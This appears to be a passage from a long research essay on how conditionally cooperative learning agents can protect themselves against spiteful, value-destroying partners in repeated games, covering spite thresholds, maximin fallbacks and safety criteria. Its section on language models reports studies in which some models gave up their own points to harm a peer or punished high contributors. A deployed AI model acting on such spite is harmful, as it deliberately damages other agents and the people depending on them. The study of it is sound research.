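The plain dilemma also gives a hostile partner few ways to do harm. The worst it can do to a defecting agent is defect, which a selfish partner would do anyway. Similarly, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld guesses that spite has mattered little in prisoner's dilemma tournaments because players have no way to hurt each other at little loss to themselves. He expects more complex games to offer such ways.

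The games in Peysakhovich and Lerer's tests are more complex but share this feature. In Coins, Pong and Fishery, a player hurts its partner by taking a coin, a point or a young fish, and earns something each time. A spiteful partner would therefore play much like a greedy one.

### How much spite it takes

Few partners would care only about the agent's losses, so suppose the partner maximizes its own payoff minus λ times the agent's, where λ is the spite weight. The partner will sacrifice up to λ units of its own payoff to take one unit from the agent. At λ = 0 it is selfish, and at λ = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two payoffs.

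Take a farsighted partner facing CCC with a leniency α of 0.05. It has two serious options:

- **Cheat slightly.** It defects in one round out of twenty, earns 3.1 and leaves the agent with 2.85. This is worth 3.1 − 2.85λ to it.
- **Destroy.** It earns 0 and leaves the agent with −4, which is worth 4λ.

Cooperating in most rounds and destroying value are worth the same to the partner at λ = 3.1/6.85, or about 0.45. The partner keeps cooperating in most rounds when λ is below that value and destroys when it is above. Steady defection is worth 1 − λ, which is never the best of the three.

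A shortsighted partner has a lower threshold for destroying value. Once the agent has fallen back, this partner compares only Defect, worth 1 − λ, with Destroy, worth 4λ, so it chooses Destroy whenever λ exceeds 0.2.

| Spite weight λ | Agent's average with a farsighted partner | Agent's average with a shortsighted partner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 2.85 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.45 | 2.85 | −4 |
| Above 0.45 | −4 | −4 |

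The 2.85 in the middle row depends on cooperation never breaking down. At λ = 0.3, a partner who wants to restore cooperation must accept rounds in which it gets nothing and the agent gets 5. It values each of these rounds at −1.5, when it could have had 1.2 by destroying value instead. A perfectly patient partner would still accept them to regain cooperation, but one that discounts the future might not.

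Each threshold is what the partner gives up by choosing Destroy, divided by what the agent loses. For the shortsighted partner the threshold is 1/5, and it would fall to zero if Destroy gave the partner the same payoff as Defect.

In the plain prisoner's dilemma, by comparison, a farsighted partner stops cooperating only when λ exceeds 1.14, so it must care more about the agent's losses than its own gains. Even then it can only defect, and the agent still earns 1.

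Leniency raises the farsighted threshold by making cooperation more profitable for the partner, which offsets its spite. For any α, the threshold is (3 + 2α)/(7 − 3α). At α = 2/3, the most lenient setting that still secures the equilibrium payoff against a farsighted selfish partner, cooperation survives until λ reaches 0.87. But at that setting the agent lets its partner cheat in two rounds out of three and earns only 1.

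### When falling back makes things worse

A partner who destroys value gives up much less of its own payoff once the agent has stopped cooperating. Against a cooperating agent, the partner gets −1 by destroying instead of the 5 it could have had by defecting, so it gives up 6 to take 4 from the agent, or 1.5 per unit of harm. Against a defecting agent, it gives up 1 to take 5, or 0.2 per unit of harm.

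So a shortsighted partner with λ anywhere between 0.2 and 1.5 would defect against an unconditional cooperator, who would earn 0. With the same partner, a CCC agent earns 0 in the first round, falls back, and then gets −4 in every later round, so it would have done better never to fall back. Withdrawing cooperation deters only a partner who values it, and in this game it also removes the partner's main reason not to destroy.

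The agent can't tell that its partner is destroying value. It compares its average payoff with τ and does the same thing whether that average is 2.8 or −4. Neither of its two policies would help anyway, because Cooperate and Defect both earn −4 against Destroy.

amTFT is even easier to hurt, because destroying lowers its running total of the partner's gains by 4 and each defection raises it by only 2. A partner can therefore destroy once, defect twice and repeat, and the total never rises above zero. The partner earns −1, 5 and 5, an average of 3, the same as for steady cooperation. The agent earns −4, 0 and 0, an average of −1.33, and never stops cooperating. Because this cycle costs the partner nothing, the slightest spite is enough to make it attractive.

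### Equal payoffs are not a floor

Some strategies do guarantee a result against every opponent, whatever it wants. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can, on its own, fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. In some games, for example, it can ensure that it earns exactly twice as much as its opponent. Strategies that fix such a relation are called *zero-determinant strategies*, after the algebra in the original proof.

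Tit-for-tat is one of them, and it makes both players earn the same average payoff in the long run. If the partner defects while the tit-for-tat player cooperates, the player falls 5 behind. It then defects until the partner cooperates again, and in that round it gains the 5 back. The gap between their totals is never more than 5, so the gap between their averages shrinks to zero.

*Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games* (McAvoy and Nowak, 2019) describes a strategy by its *feasible region*, the set of all payoff pairs that opponents can produce against it. This region is a two-dimensional area for most strategies and a line for a zero-determinant strategy. The agent's payoff floor is its lowest payoff anywhere in the region. In a two-move game, if a strategy depends only on the previous round and always gives both moves some chance, the region is a polygon determined by the payoffs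 against 11 particular opponents.

For tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, the line runs from mutual defection, where both earn 1, to mutual cooperation, where both earn 3. Tit-for-tat keeps the players on this line, but the opponent chooses where on it they end up.

*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends these strategies to games with changing states. Its theorem replaces a condition on long-run payoffs with one on neighboring rounds. To keep a weighted combination of the two players' long-run payoffs at zero, the agent needs a function of the current state and its own move. In each round, the weighted combination of that round's payoffs must equal the function's current value minus its expected discounted value in the next round, apart from a correction for the starting state. Added up over the whole game,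 these differences cancel, whatever the opponent does.

The agent can learn such a strategy by training one neural network to choose moves and another to represent the function, using the remaining imbalance as the error to reduce. McAvoy and colleagues trained an agent against 100 random opponents, one after another, in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Its feasible region shrank to roughly the same line as tit-for-tat's. The result was similar in a two-state version of the Coins game.

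These agents can reach the good end of the line only if their opponent is selfish. McAvoy and colleagues say that the outcome is predictable if the opponent is "motivated to improve its own score." Even a selfish opponent may not reach that end. In a version of the game where most rounds paid nothing, some selfish learners made little progress, although the trained agent had already aligned the two players' interests.

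In the larger example game, an agent that can see both payoffs can enforce equal average payoffs by exiting whenever its total is behind its partner's and cooperating otherwise. The agent always gains at least 0.5 on its partner by exiting and never gains on it by cooperating, so the two averages converge.

- If the partner always cooperates, both earn 3.
- If the partner always defects, the agent cooperates once and then exits ten times to catch up. Both earn 0.45, less than half the equilibrium payoff.
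- If the partner always destroys, the agent cooperates once, exits twice and starts again. Both earn −1.

In the last case, the agent has kept its guarantee and still loses 1 a round, when exiting every time would have earned 0.5. It does worse because it aims for equality. Whenever it catches up with its partner, it goes back to cooperating and exposes itself again.

The rule does make a partner lose more by acting on spite. Since both players always end up with the same average payoff, the partner can't lower the agent's payoff by 1 without losing 1 itself. A farsighted partner therefore prefers full cooperation for any λ below 1, whereas under CCC the threshold is 0.45. Above 1, it pushes both payoffs as low as they can go, and keeping them equal does not prevent this.

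### Where spite comes from

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences. The definition covers a general wish to harm, vengefulness, and hostility toward a particular group. It excludes an agent that harms others only to influence their later behavior, although its partner may be unable to tell the difference.

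They suggest four ways in which training could produce spite. One is that spite can work as a commitment, because others give way to an agent that seems willing to accept losses in a fight. Another is that harming others may directly improve an agent's score. An agent could also learn spite from human examples or feedback, or generalize badly from training that rewarded something else.

Scoring rules are the easiest source of this motive to quantify. Oesterheld points out that a tournament that rewards rank gives players a reason to give up a little of their own score to lower a rival's by a lot. Suppose each player's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. With two players, λ is 1. With three it is 0.5, still enough to end cooperation with the CCC agent above, and with five it is 0.25, enough to make a shortsighted partner destroy value during the fallback. In larger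 tournaments, each rival matters less. Oesterheld proposes splitting the players into two groups, having each player meet only members of the other group, and ranking players only within their own group.

*Prejudice driven spite* (2025) gives some support to the idea that population size affects spite. It uses an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, and reports that spite becomes less common in larger populations when selection is strong.

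Punishments that are never triggered could also produce a partner who wants to destroy value. If two agents learn to cooperate under the threat of permanent retaliation, the retaliation never happens during training, so nothing corrects it if it is excessive. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could select for agents that want to harm anyone they see as a defector. A CCC agent that fell back after a run of bad luck would look like a defector to such a partner.

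### Spite in language models

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave eight language models menus of points for themselves and a peer. In one menu, the model and the peer could receive 5 and 7, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. The model's choice roughly measures λ. Choosing the second option over the first means giving up 1 point to take 6 from the peer, which is worthwhile if λ is above 1/6. The third option is worthwhile only if λ is above 2/3, and the last only if it is above 3/4.

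Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing the second option and gave ethical reasons for it. Llama 4 Maverick moved on to options that reduced its own payoff and imposed heavy penalties on the peer. Choosing those options from this menu would imply a λ of at least 2/3. With another menu, a Qwen model cooperated at first, then gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move.

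These choices probably overstate how spiteful the models would be elsewhere. The instructions described an evaluation and stated whether each model was ahead or behind, so a model could reasonably conclude it was supposed to win. A preference for not falling behind, without any wish to harm, would also explain the second option. The peer's moves were invented, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

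*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish each other, some models punished the players who had contributed most. The models that did this most strongly did so from the first round, so they weren't retaliating for earlier punishment. However, the effect changed direction between models of different sizes and varied a lot with the wording of the instructions, so it would be hard to estimate a stable λ for such a partner.

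### Are such partners too rare to matter?

People usually reply that very few partners would accept a loss to hurt someone for no benefit. Experiments with people partly support this. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) let 346 participants change an anonymous stranger's score once, giving up 1 point for every 3 points they added or removed. Only 8.4% removed points, 66% added some, and the rest did nothing. At this rate, removing points is worthwhile only if λ is above 1/3.

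The true share may be even lower. Only nine of the 16 participants who removed points and later answered a question about what they had done described it correctly, so some may have misunderstood the task. Watson and colleagues also argue that earlier experiments found more spite partly because participants could only harm the other person or do nothing. However, *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* (2022) found a similar share, with 10.5% of its 172 subjects paying to destroy an anonymous partner's money.

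Spite is much more common when it is free. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, ran auctions in which the winner paid the second-highest bid. Bidders who had given up on winning could raise their bids to just below the leader's, which cost them nothing and made the winner pay more. Nobody could see who had done it. Of the 45 people who had the opportunity, 13 did the greatest possible harm at least half the time, and 14 did no harm at least half the time. Almost 70% of all choices were at one extreme or the other.

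So the share of partners who would destroy value depends heavily on how much of their own payoff they must give up to do it, and in the example game the agent's own fallback makes that sacrifice small. It also depends on how the partner has been treated. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to harm others is rare in people, while a desire to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. A vengeful partner might have a λ of zero as long as the agent cooperates and more than 0.2 once the agent defects, so it would start destroying value only when the fallback began.

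Whether rare destroyers matter to the agent depends on its other partners. Exiting in every round would earn it 0.5 from any partner. If the others are all farsighted and selfish, CCC earns 2.85 from each of them, so its overall average is still 2.3 with 8% destroyers and falls to 0.5 only when their share reaches 34%. If the others are shortsighted, CCC earns only 1 from each, and a 10% share of destroyers is enough to lower its average to 0.5.

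## Can the agent have a worst-case floor as well?

A CCC agent can have a worst-case floor if it switches from its fallback to its maximin policy when its average payoff drops below its security level, as several published learning algorithms already do. In the example game, the agent would exit instead of continuing to defect, and a partner who destroys in every round could hold it to just under 0.5 instead of −4. Using the maximin policy as the only fallback would be simpler, but the agent would earn less from selfish partners, and in some games it would reward them for defecting.

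### Three policies to fall back on

The table compares the equilibrium policy, minimax punishment and the maximin policy in the example game and in Littman and Stone's version of chicken. In chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 3 each, and two who both drive straight get 1 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5.

| Game and fallback | Agent's payoff if the partner best-responds | Agent's worst case | Most the partner can get |
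|---|---|---|---|
| **Example:** equilibrium (defect) | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| **Example:** punishment (exit) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Example:** maximin (exit) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Chicken:** equilibrium (toss a coin) | 1.25 to 3.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| **Chicken:** punishment (drive straight) | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Chicken:** maximin (swerve) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one player drives straight and the other swerves. They make poor fallbacks because the player who drives straight earns more than it would from mutual cooperation. In the coin-toss equilibrium, each player averages 2.25, which is less than either would earn from mutual cooperation.

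In chicken, the maximin policy is to always swerve. This guarantees the agent 1.5, the most it can secure, but it doesn't deter the partner from driving straight, which earns the partner 3.5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Punishment holds the partner to 1.5, but Godfather would keep punishing indefinitely, even if that left it with only 1.

### Why use a policy that doesn't guarantee its own value?

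In some games the maximin policy guarantees as much as the equilibrium pays. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, used such a game to ask why a player should follow its equilibrium policy at all. Ismail gives an equivalent version:

| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Up** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Agent plays Down** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

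In the only equilibrium, the agent plays Up three-quarters of the time and the partner plays Left half the time. The agent averages 3 and the partner 4. But if the partner always plays Right, the agent's average drops to 2, while the partner still averages 4. If the agent plays Up half the time instead, it averages 3 whatever the partner does.

The agent gains nothing by playing Up three-quarters of the time. This mix only makes the partner indifferent between Left and Right, so the partner might settle on Right. Even a best-responding partner could therefore leave the agent with less than its equilibrium payoff. CCC's guarantee has the same problem with ties.

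The case for the maximin policy isn't conclusive, though. If the partner also plays its maximin policy, choosing Left a quarter of the time, the agent could earn 4 by always playing Down. Ismail reports that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but thought the maximin policies seemed preferable. John Harsanyi had already argued in 1966 that players should use maximin policies in such games.

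Game theorists call a game *unprofitable* if its equilibrium pays no more than the players could guarantee themselves. In these games, people don't reliably play either the equilibrium or the maximin policy, which secures that guarantee. *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games* (Morgan and Sefton, 2002) tested two such games and found that neither policy accounted for more than 53% of choices.

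Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, asked how often an agent can guarantee its equilibrium payoff without relying on other players' rationality. He proved that it can in any game with two players and two moves each, provided that there are no ties or dominated moves and the agent's maximin policy requires it to randomise. If the agent's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, its security level and its equilibrium payoff are both

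(ad − bc) / (a − b − c + d).

The formula does not use the partner's payoffs. In Aumann and Maschler's game, it gives (25 − 1)/8 = 3. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) describes a similar result for games with an equilibrium in which every player uses all of its moves.

Tennenholtz's main application is sending messages over a network. Suppose two senders each choose between a fast line, worth 1 to a sender who has it alone, and a slow line, worth 0.8. If both choose the same line, each gets half its value. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each sender uses the fast line two-thirds of the time and averages 0.67, but that average drops to 0.6 if the other sender always uses the fast line. A sender who uses the fast line four-ninths of the time averages 0.67 whatever the other does.

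The result fails if the maximin policy is a single move. Tennenholtz gives a game in which the agent's payoffs are 100 and 40 in the top row and 60 and 50 in the bottom row. Always playing the bottom row guarantees the security level of 50, but the agent gets 52 in the only equilibrium.

To measure such gaps, Tennenholtz calls a policy *C-competitive* if it guarantees at least 1/C of the equilibrium payoff. For example, when many senders share two lines, a sender can guarantee about eight-ninths of its equilibrium payoff, so C is 9/8. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, always defecting has a C of 1. In the example game, Exit has a C of 2, because it guarantees 0.5 and the equilibrium payoff is 1.

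One extra move can make the gap much larger. Ismail gives each player in Aumann and Maschler's game a third move. A player who uses it gets 0, and an opponent who doesn't use it loses a tiny amount. The agent still gets 3 in the old equilibrium, but its security level drops from 3 to 0. An agent that always played its maximin policy would give up that payoff of 3 to avoid a tiny loss.

### Criteria for a safe learner

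An agent doesn't have to choose one policy for the whole game. It can aim for a high payoff and use its maximin policy only when that fails. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into three requirements for the agent's average payoff:

- **Targeted optimality.** Against a chosen class of partners, the agent earns within ε of what a best response to the actual partner would earn.
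- **Compatibility.** Against a copy of itself, it earns at least within ε of the payoff from some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players.
- **Safety.** Against any partner at all, it earns at least its security level minus ε.

The agent must meet these requirements with high probability after a learning period of reasonable length. Powers and Shoham leave the class of partners unspecified because no agent can learn to do well against every partner.

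CCC fails the safety requirement. No-regret learners satisfy it, but they end up defecting even against tit-for-tat, which costs them the gains from cooperation.

Powers and Shoham's algorithm, MetaStrategy, targets partners who choose their moves with fixed probabilities:

1. It starts with a version of Bully that can randomise, and sees whether the partner gives in.
2. If Bully is earning less than it should, MetaStrategy may switch at random to a best response to the partner's past moves.
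3. After this trial period, it picks a main strategy. If the partner's recent moves have about the same frequencies as its early ones, MetaStrategy best-responds to them. Otherwise it keeps Bully if Bully is paying off, and if not, it best-responds to the partner's most recent moves.
4. From then on, it compares its average with its security level. If the average is too low, it plays its maximin policy for a fixed number of rounds and checks again.

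The last step provides the safety guarantee. The switch is temporary, so MetaStrategy returns to its main strategy once its average has recovered.

### How safe learners did in tournaments

Powers and Shoham tested MetaStrategy on GAMUT, a large collection of standard games. Each pair of algorithms played 200,000 rounds, and the averages covered the last 20,000. MetaStrategy earned more than any other entrant against every opponent except itself. Bully earned more against MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy earned against itself, because MetaStrategy always gives in to Bully.

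In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham extended the approach to partners whose moves depend on the last few rounds, such as tit-for-tat. Their algorithm, Manipulator, learns how the partner responds to each recent history and looks for the strategy with the highest payoff against that partner. It replaces Bully with a version of Godfather that can randomise, but still plays its maximin policy whenever its average payoff is below the security level.

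Manipulator can't be fully optimal against every such partner, because unforgiving partners cause the same difficulty as in Loftin and Oliehoek's example. Powers and Shoham therefore either exclude unforgiving partners or require only the best payoff still available after the learning period. The learning period grows exponentially with the length of the partner's memory.

Manipulator earned the most in nearly every game, and it earned more against copies of itself than any other algorithm did. It did much worse in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and Shapley's game, the most adversarial games in the tournament. Godfather has no deals to offer in such games, and modelling the partner's memory gives no particular advantage over a partner that is also adapting. The safety guarantee still applies in these games, but it ensures only the security level.

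A later tournament suggests how much an agent loses by always playing maximin. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, report that two maximin players averaged 0.103 with each other, while two agents that tried to coordinate and kept maximin in reserve averaged 0.496. They also tried replacing the reserve policy with a no-regret learner, which has the same security guarantee in two-player games but can take advantage of a partner that isn't hostile. This brought moderate gains and rarely did harm.

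The opponents in these tournaments were learners and fixed strategies, and none of them aimed to lower the agent's payoff at the expense of its own. The safety claims about value-destroying partners therefore depend mainly on the proofs.

### What CMLeS and M-Qubed added

*Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) introduced CMLeS, which needs only an upper limit on the length of the partner's memory. It works out the actual length as it plays, so it doesn't waste time exploring long histories that don't affect what the partner does.

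CMLeS achieves safety by making up its losses. It learns in a series of runs and checks its average payoff before each one. If the average is more than ε below the security level, it plays its maximin policy until the average recovers. After enough runs, even a very bad run can't pull the average more than 2ε below the security level.

Chakraborty and Stone tested a simplified version of CMLeS in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where the partners defected if the agent had defected in any of the last five rounds. The learning part of CMLeS found the length of the partners' memory in about 2,000 rounds and was playing almost optimally after 20,000. The simplified version didn't use the series of runs, so the experiment did not test the repayment rule.

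CMLeS is also a poor model for a conditional cooperator because it guarantees that copies of the algorithm will converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection, so two CMLeS agents would earn much less than two CCC agents.

*Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes M-Qubed, which comes closer to CCC. M-Qubed sees its partner's moves but not its partner's payoffs. It starts with very high estimates of what each move will earn, which makes it more likely to keep trying risky moves such as cooperation until experience lowers the estimates.

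M-Qubed's safety comes from a fixed loss budget. It tracks how far its total payoff has fallen below what its security level would have earned. If this shortfall ever reaches the budget, M-Qubed plays its maximin policy for the rest of the game. The shortfall therefore either never reaches the budget or reaches it and isn't expected to grow afterwards. In both cases it is bounded, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

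Crandall and Goodrich tested M-Qubed in rock-paper-scissors against a "seer", an adversary that knew its current strategy. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. M-Qubed's average score was close to 0 at first and reached its security level of 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds. Versions without the loss budget stayed below 0.5 for all 10,000 rounds.

M-Qubed also won a tournament of 17 algorithms over 12 games, averaging 0.616 a round to the runner-up's 0.600. Like MetaStrategy, it was weak in games that reward bullying. It came eighth in chicken, tenth in battle of the sexes and eleventh in a coordination game, where stubborn players did better.

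A fixed budget guarantees the full security level instead of the security level minus ε, but the switch is permanent. In the example game, if a partner destroyed value early on and then reformed, the agent would still exit forever and get 0.5 a round. MetaStrategy's temporary switch suits a conditional cooperator better because it lets cooperation resume.

### A combined rule for the example game

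Adding MetaStrategy's switch to CCC gives the following rule, with ε as a small positive margin:

- If the agent's average is above τ, it cooperates.
- If the average is at or below τ but at least 0.5 − ε, it defects.
- If the average is below 0.5 − ε, it exits.

None of these papers proposes this exact rule, which combines published parts. The results below are calculated from the payoff table, not measured in experiments.

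To see why the rule provides a floor, suppose the agent keeps track of its debt, the amount by which its total payoff falls short of 0.5 a round. When the average is below 0.5 − ε, the agent exits and earns exactly 0.5, so the debt stays the same. When the average is at least 0.5 − ε after t rounds, the debt is at most εt, and the next round can add no more than 4.5, because the worst payoff is −4. The debt after t rounds therefore never exceeds εt + 4.5, which means that

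average payoff after t rounds ≥ 0.5 − ε − 4.5/t.

This holds against every partner and in every round, even if the averages never converge. With ε = 0.1, the agent's average after 450 rounds is at least 0.39.

A partner who always destroys comes close to this limit. The agent cooperates in the first round, gets −4, and then exits for 44 rounds until its average is back to 0.4. It then tries defecting, gets −4 again, and exits for another 44 rounds. After 1,000 rounds it has earned 396.5, whereas the original CCC agent would have lost 4,000.

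### What the floor costs with selfish partners

A farsighted selfish partner behaves as it did before. Assuming a leniency of 0.05, it can still average 3.1 a round by cheating in one round out of twenty. If it pushes the agent's average below τ, it gets at most 1 a round while the agent defects and at most 0 while the agent exits. The agent therefore still averages 2.85.

With a shortsighted partner, the agent loses a little at the start. The partner defects in the first round while the agent cooperates, so the agent's average is 0. With ε at 0.1, the agent then exits for four rounds, which raises its average to 0.4. After that, both players defect and the agent earns 1 a round. Over 99 rounds it earns 96, compared with 98 for the original CCC agent.

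A smaller margin raises the floor but lengthens this delay. With ε at 0.01, the agent would exit for 49 rounds after the same first defection. It could avoid most of the delay by checking its average only after a trial period, as MetaStrategy does.

The floor does not reduce the agent's long-run average payoff, because a player's equilibrium payoff is never below its security level. If the partner ends up playing its half of the equilibrium, the agent's average approaches ρ_DD, which is at least v and so above v − ε. The average can then fall below v − ε in only a finite number of rounds, which don't affect the long-run average. The margin ε matters most in unprofitable games, where ρ_DD equals v and random variation in the rewards could otherwise trigger the switch repeatedly.

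This has some experimental support. Crandall and Goodrich removed the maximin policy and the loss budget from M-Qubed and found no measurable difference in how well two copies cooperated over ten games.

The floor also holds in some cases where the original guarantee fails. If a tie leads a best-responding partner to settle on Destroy, the agent still gets at least 0.5 − ε in the long run. The same floor limits the damage from a partner's mistakes.

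### How the floor deters a spiteful partner

The rule also makes spite less rewarding, because a farsighted partner with spite weight λ can no longer hold the agent to −4 by destroying in every round.

The most harmful plan that still pays the partner well is to keep the agent's average just high enough to stop it from exiting. While the agent defects, the partner defects in nine rounds out of ten and destroys in the tenth. The agent averages (9 × 1 − 4)/10 = 0.5, and the partner averages 0.9. If ε is close to zero, the partner can't push the agent any lower, so its options are:

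- **Cheat slightly.** This is worth 3.1 − 2.85λ, as before.
- **Defect and sometimes destroy.** This is worth 0.9 − 0.5λ.

The two are equal at a spite weight of λ = 2.2/2.35, or about 0.94, compared with about 0.45 under CCC alone. A larger margin ε lowers this break-even weight slightly, to about 0.91 at ε = 0.1.

The table shows the agent's long-run average under both rules, with ε close to zero.

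| Spite weight λ | Farsighted partner: CCC | Farsighted partner: combined rule | Shortsighted partner: CCC | Shortsighted partner: combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.45 | 2.85 | 2.85 | −4 | at least 0.5 |
| 0.45 to 0.94 | −4 | 2.85 | −4 | at least 0.5 |
| Above 0.94 | −4 | 0.5 | −4 | at least 0.5 |

A shortsighted partner still starts destroying at λ = 0.2, because it doesn't anticipate that the agent will exit. The rule therefore limits the damage but doesn't deter the partner. If such a partner is slow to adapt, it will do less harm than the table allows for, because it mostly faces an agent that exits, and destroying then lowers its own payoff by 1 without lowering the agent's.

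Raising the leniency α from 0.05 to 0.1 would also deter a farsighted partner that cares only about the difference between the two payoffs (λ = 1), because the break-even weight would rise to about 1.05. The agent would then earn 2.7 instead of 2.85 from farsighted selfish partners.

### When a floor invites bullying

The floor strengthens deterrence in the example game because Exit is both the maximin policy and the harshest punishment. In chicken, however, the maximin policy is to swerve, which rewards a bully for driving straight.

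Powers and colleagues use the game of chicken to show that a safety guarantee can conflict with stability. If a partner knows that the agent must earn its security level against everyone, the partner's best plan is to keep driving straight until the agent gives way. Two algorithms that both guarantee their security levels therefore can't be best responses to each other in this game.

The smaller the margin ε, the less the agent can punish a partner that exploits it. Suppose Godfather uses the same safety switch in Littman and Stone's version of chicken, and its partner always drives straight. Godfather gets 1 when it punishes and 1.5 when it swerves, so it can punish in at most a fraction 2ε of the rounds without its average falling below 1.5 − ε. The partner gets 1 in those rounds and 3.5 in the others, so it averages at least 3.5 − 5ε.

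With ε at 0.05, bullying earns the partner 3.25, more than the 3 it would get from cooperating. With ε at 0.2, bullying earns it only 2.5, so a farsighted selfish partner would cooperate, but the agent's guaranteed payoff falls from 1.45 to 1.3. The partner does equally well by bullying or cooperating at ε = 0.1. In a game like this, the agent can keep its threat credible only by accepting a floor noticeably below its security level.

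## What would protection against value-destroying partners require?

In the example game, an agent that switches to Exit after heavy losses never averages much less than 0.5 in the long run. The switch works because the agent sees each loss immediately and can still earn 0.5 no matter how much damage its partner has done. In a game without these features, the agent has to take precautions before it sees any damage, or the game has to limit what a partner can do.

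### Damage that lasts

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Fishery, new fish appear at random no matter how many the players have caught, so nobody can empty the lake. A simplified version shows what happens if somebody can. Each season, one young fish appears on each side. If both players spare the young fish, each later catches a mature one worth 3. If both catch everything, each gets 1. If only one catches everything, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0.

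Suppose the partner can also poison the lake, after which no fish appear again. It does so in the eleventh season, after ten seasons of cooperation. The agent has earned 30 and gets nothing that season, so its average drops to 2.73. This is below τ, which is 2.85 with a leniency of 0.05, so the agent falls back in the next season. It could not have reacted faster, but there are no fish left to catch, so its long-run average is 0.

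Reward ergodicity excludes this version of the game, because two cooperators would average 3 in a healthy lake and 0 in a poisoned one. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that an agent could handle some non-ergodic games by comparing the two players' rewards. For example, if some unknown factor multiplies both rewards, a cheat still earns noticeably more than its victim. But this comparison would not expose a poisoner, because the poisoner also ends up with nothing.

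A maximin switch doesn't help here either, even if the agent has a safe option. Suppose the agent can guard the lake, which prevents poisoning but leaves it time to earn only 0.5 a season. If it starts guarding only after its average has fallen, it gets 0, because by then the lake is dead. The combined rule's floor depended on the agent being able to stop its losses at any time by exiting. But after a poisoning, whatever the agent does, it falls another 0.5 each season behind what guarding from the start would have secured.

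The agent therefore has to decide in advance how much risk to accept. If every unguarded season carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of poisoning, an agent that cooperates and never guards can expect to earn about 3,000 before the lake dies. An agent that always guards needs about 6,000 seasons to earn that much, but it keeps earning after that. Over 100 seasons, the expected total is 285 for cooperating and 50 for guarding. The long-run average is a poor guide to this choice because guarding has the higher average no matter how small the risk is.

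### Losses before the agent reacts

Even reversible damage adds up until the agent reacts. Suppose the agent in the example game learns each payoff 100 rounds late, and its partner always destroys. The agent cooperates for 101 rounds and loses 404 before it sees its first loss. Under the combined rule with ε = 0.1, it then exits, but its total payoff after 1,000 rounds is only 45.5, compared with 396.5 without the delay. In general, a delay of d rounds multiplies the 4.5/t term in the combined rule's floor by d + 1.

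Random rewards have a similar effect. In the risky version of Pong, the average loss per conceded point is 2, with a standard deviation of 6. Even after 36 conceded points, the agent's estimate of the average has a standard error of 1. A threshold strict enough to catch a saboteur early would also punish many unlucky cooperators.

An agent that can see its partner's actions doesn't have to wait for the damage to judge them. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference between judging actions and judging results with an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, in which one player divides a sum of money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an uneven split. If a player chose the first die and happened to get an uneven split, an agent that judges only by results would treat that player as a defector, while an agent that judges by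 the choice of die would not.

To detect a saboteur, the agent must also count the harm to itself, which Morri and colleagues' switching rule does but amTFT does not. It could then flag sabotage as soon as the partner commits it, though in the poisoned lake that would be too late to prevent the harm.

### When the worst case is bad anyway

A floor at the security level gives little protection if that level is very low. Without Exit, the agent in the example game would have a security level of −4, because a destroying partner leaves it with −4 whether it cooperates or defects. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, point out that limiting an agent's risk has no effect in such games. If the partner has a move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case, so a rule that allows only policies with a good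 enough worst case allows all of them.

The floor also protects only the agent. When the agent exits and its partner destroys, the agent gets 0.5 and the partner gets −1, for a total of −0.5, compared with 6 from mutual cooperation. If other people depended on what the two produce together, the agent's exit would not protect them.

### Learning how a hostile partner behaves

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that an agent often cannot beat its security level by learning how its partner responds. Their learner plays T separate games of fixed length. In each game, the adversary can choose its policy based on every policy the learner has used so far, including the current one.

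They measure the learner's *policy regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by following the best single policy in every game, given how the adversary would have responded to that policy. Loftin and Oliehoek use a similar measure, adaptive regret. The results depend on what the adversary remembers and whether it changes how it responds.

| How the adversary chooses its policy | What the learner can expect |
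|---|---|
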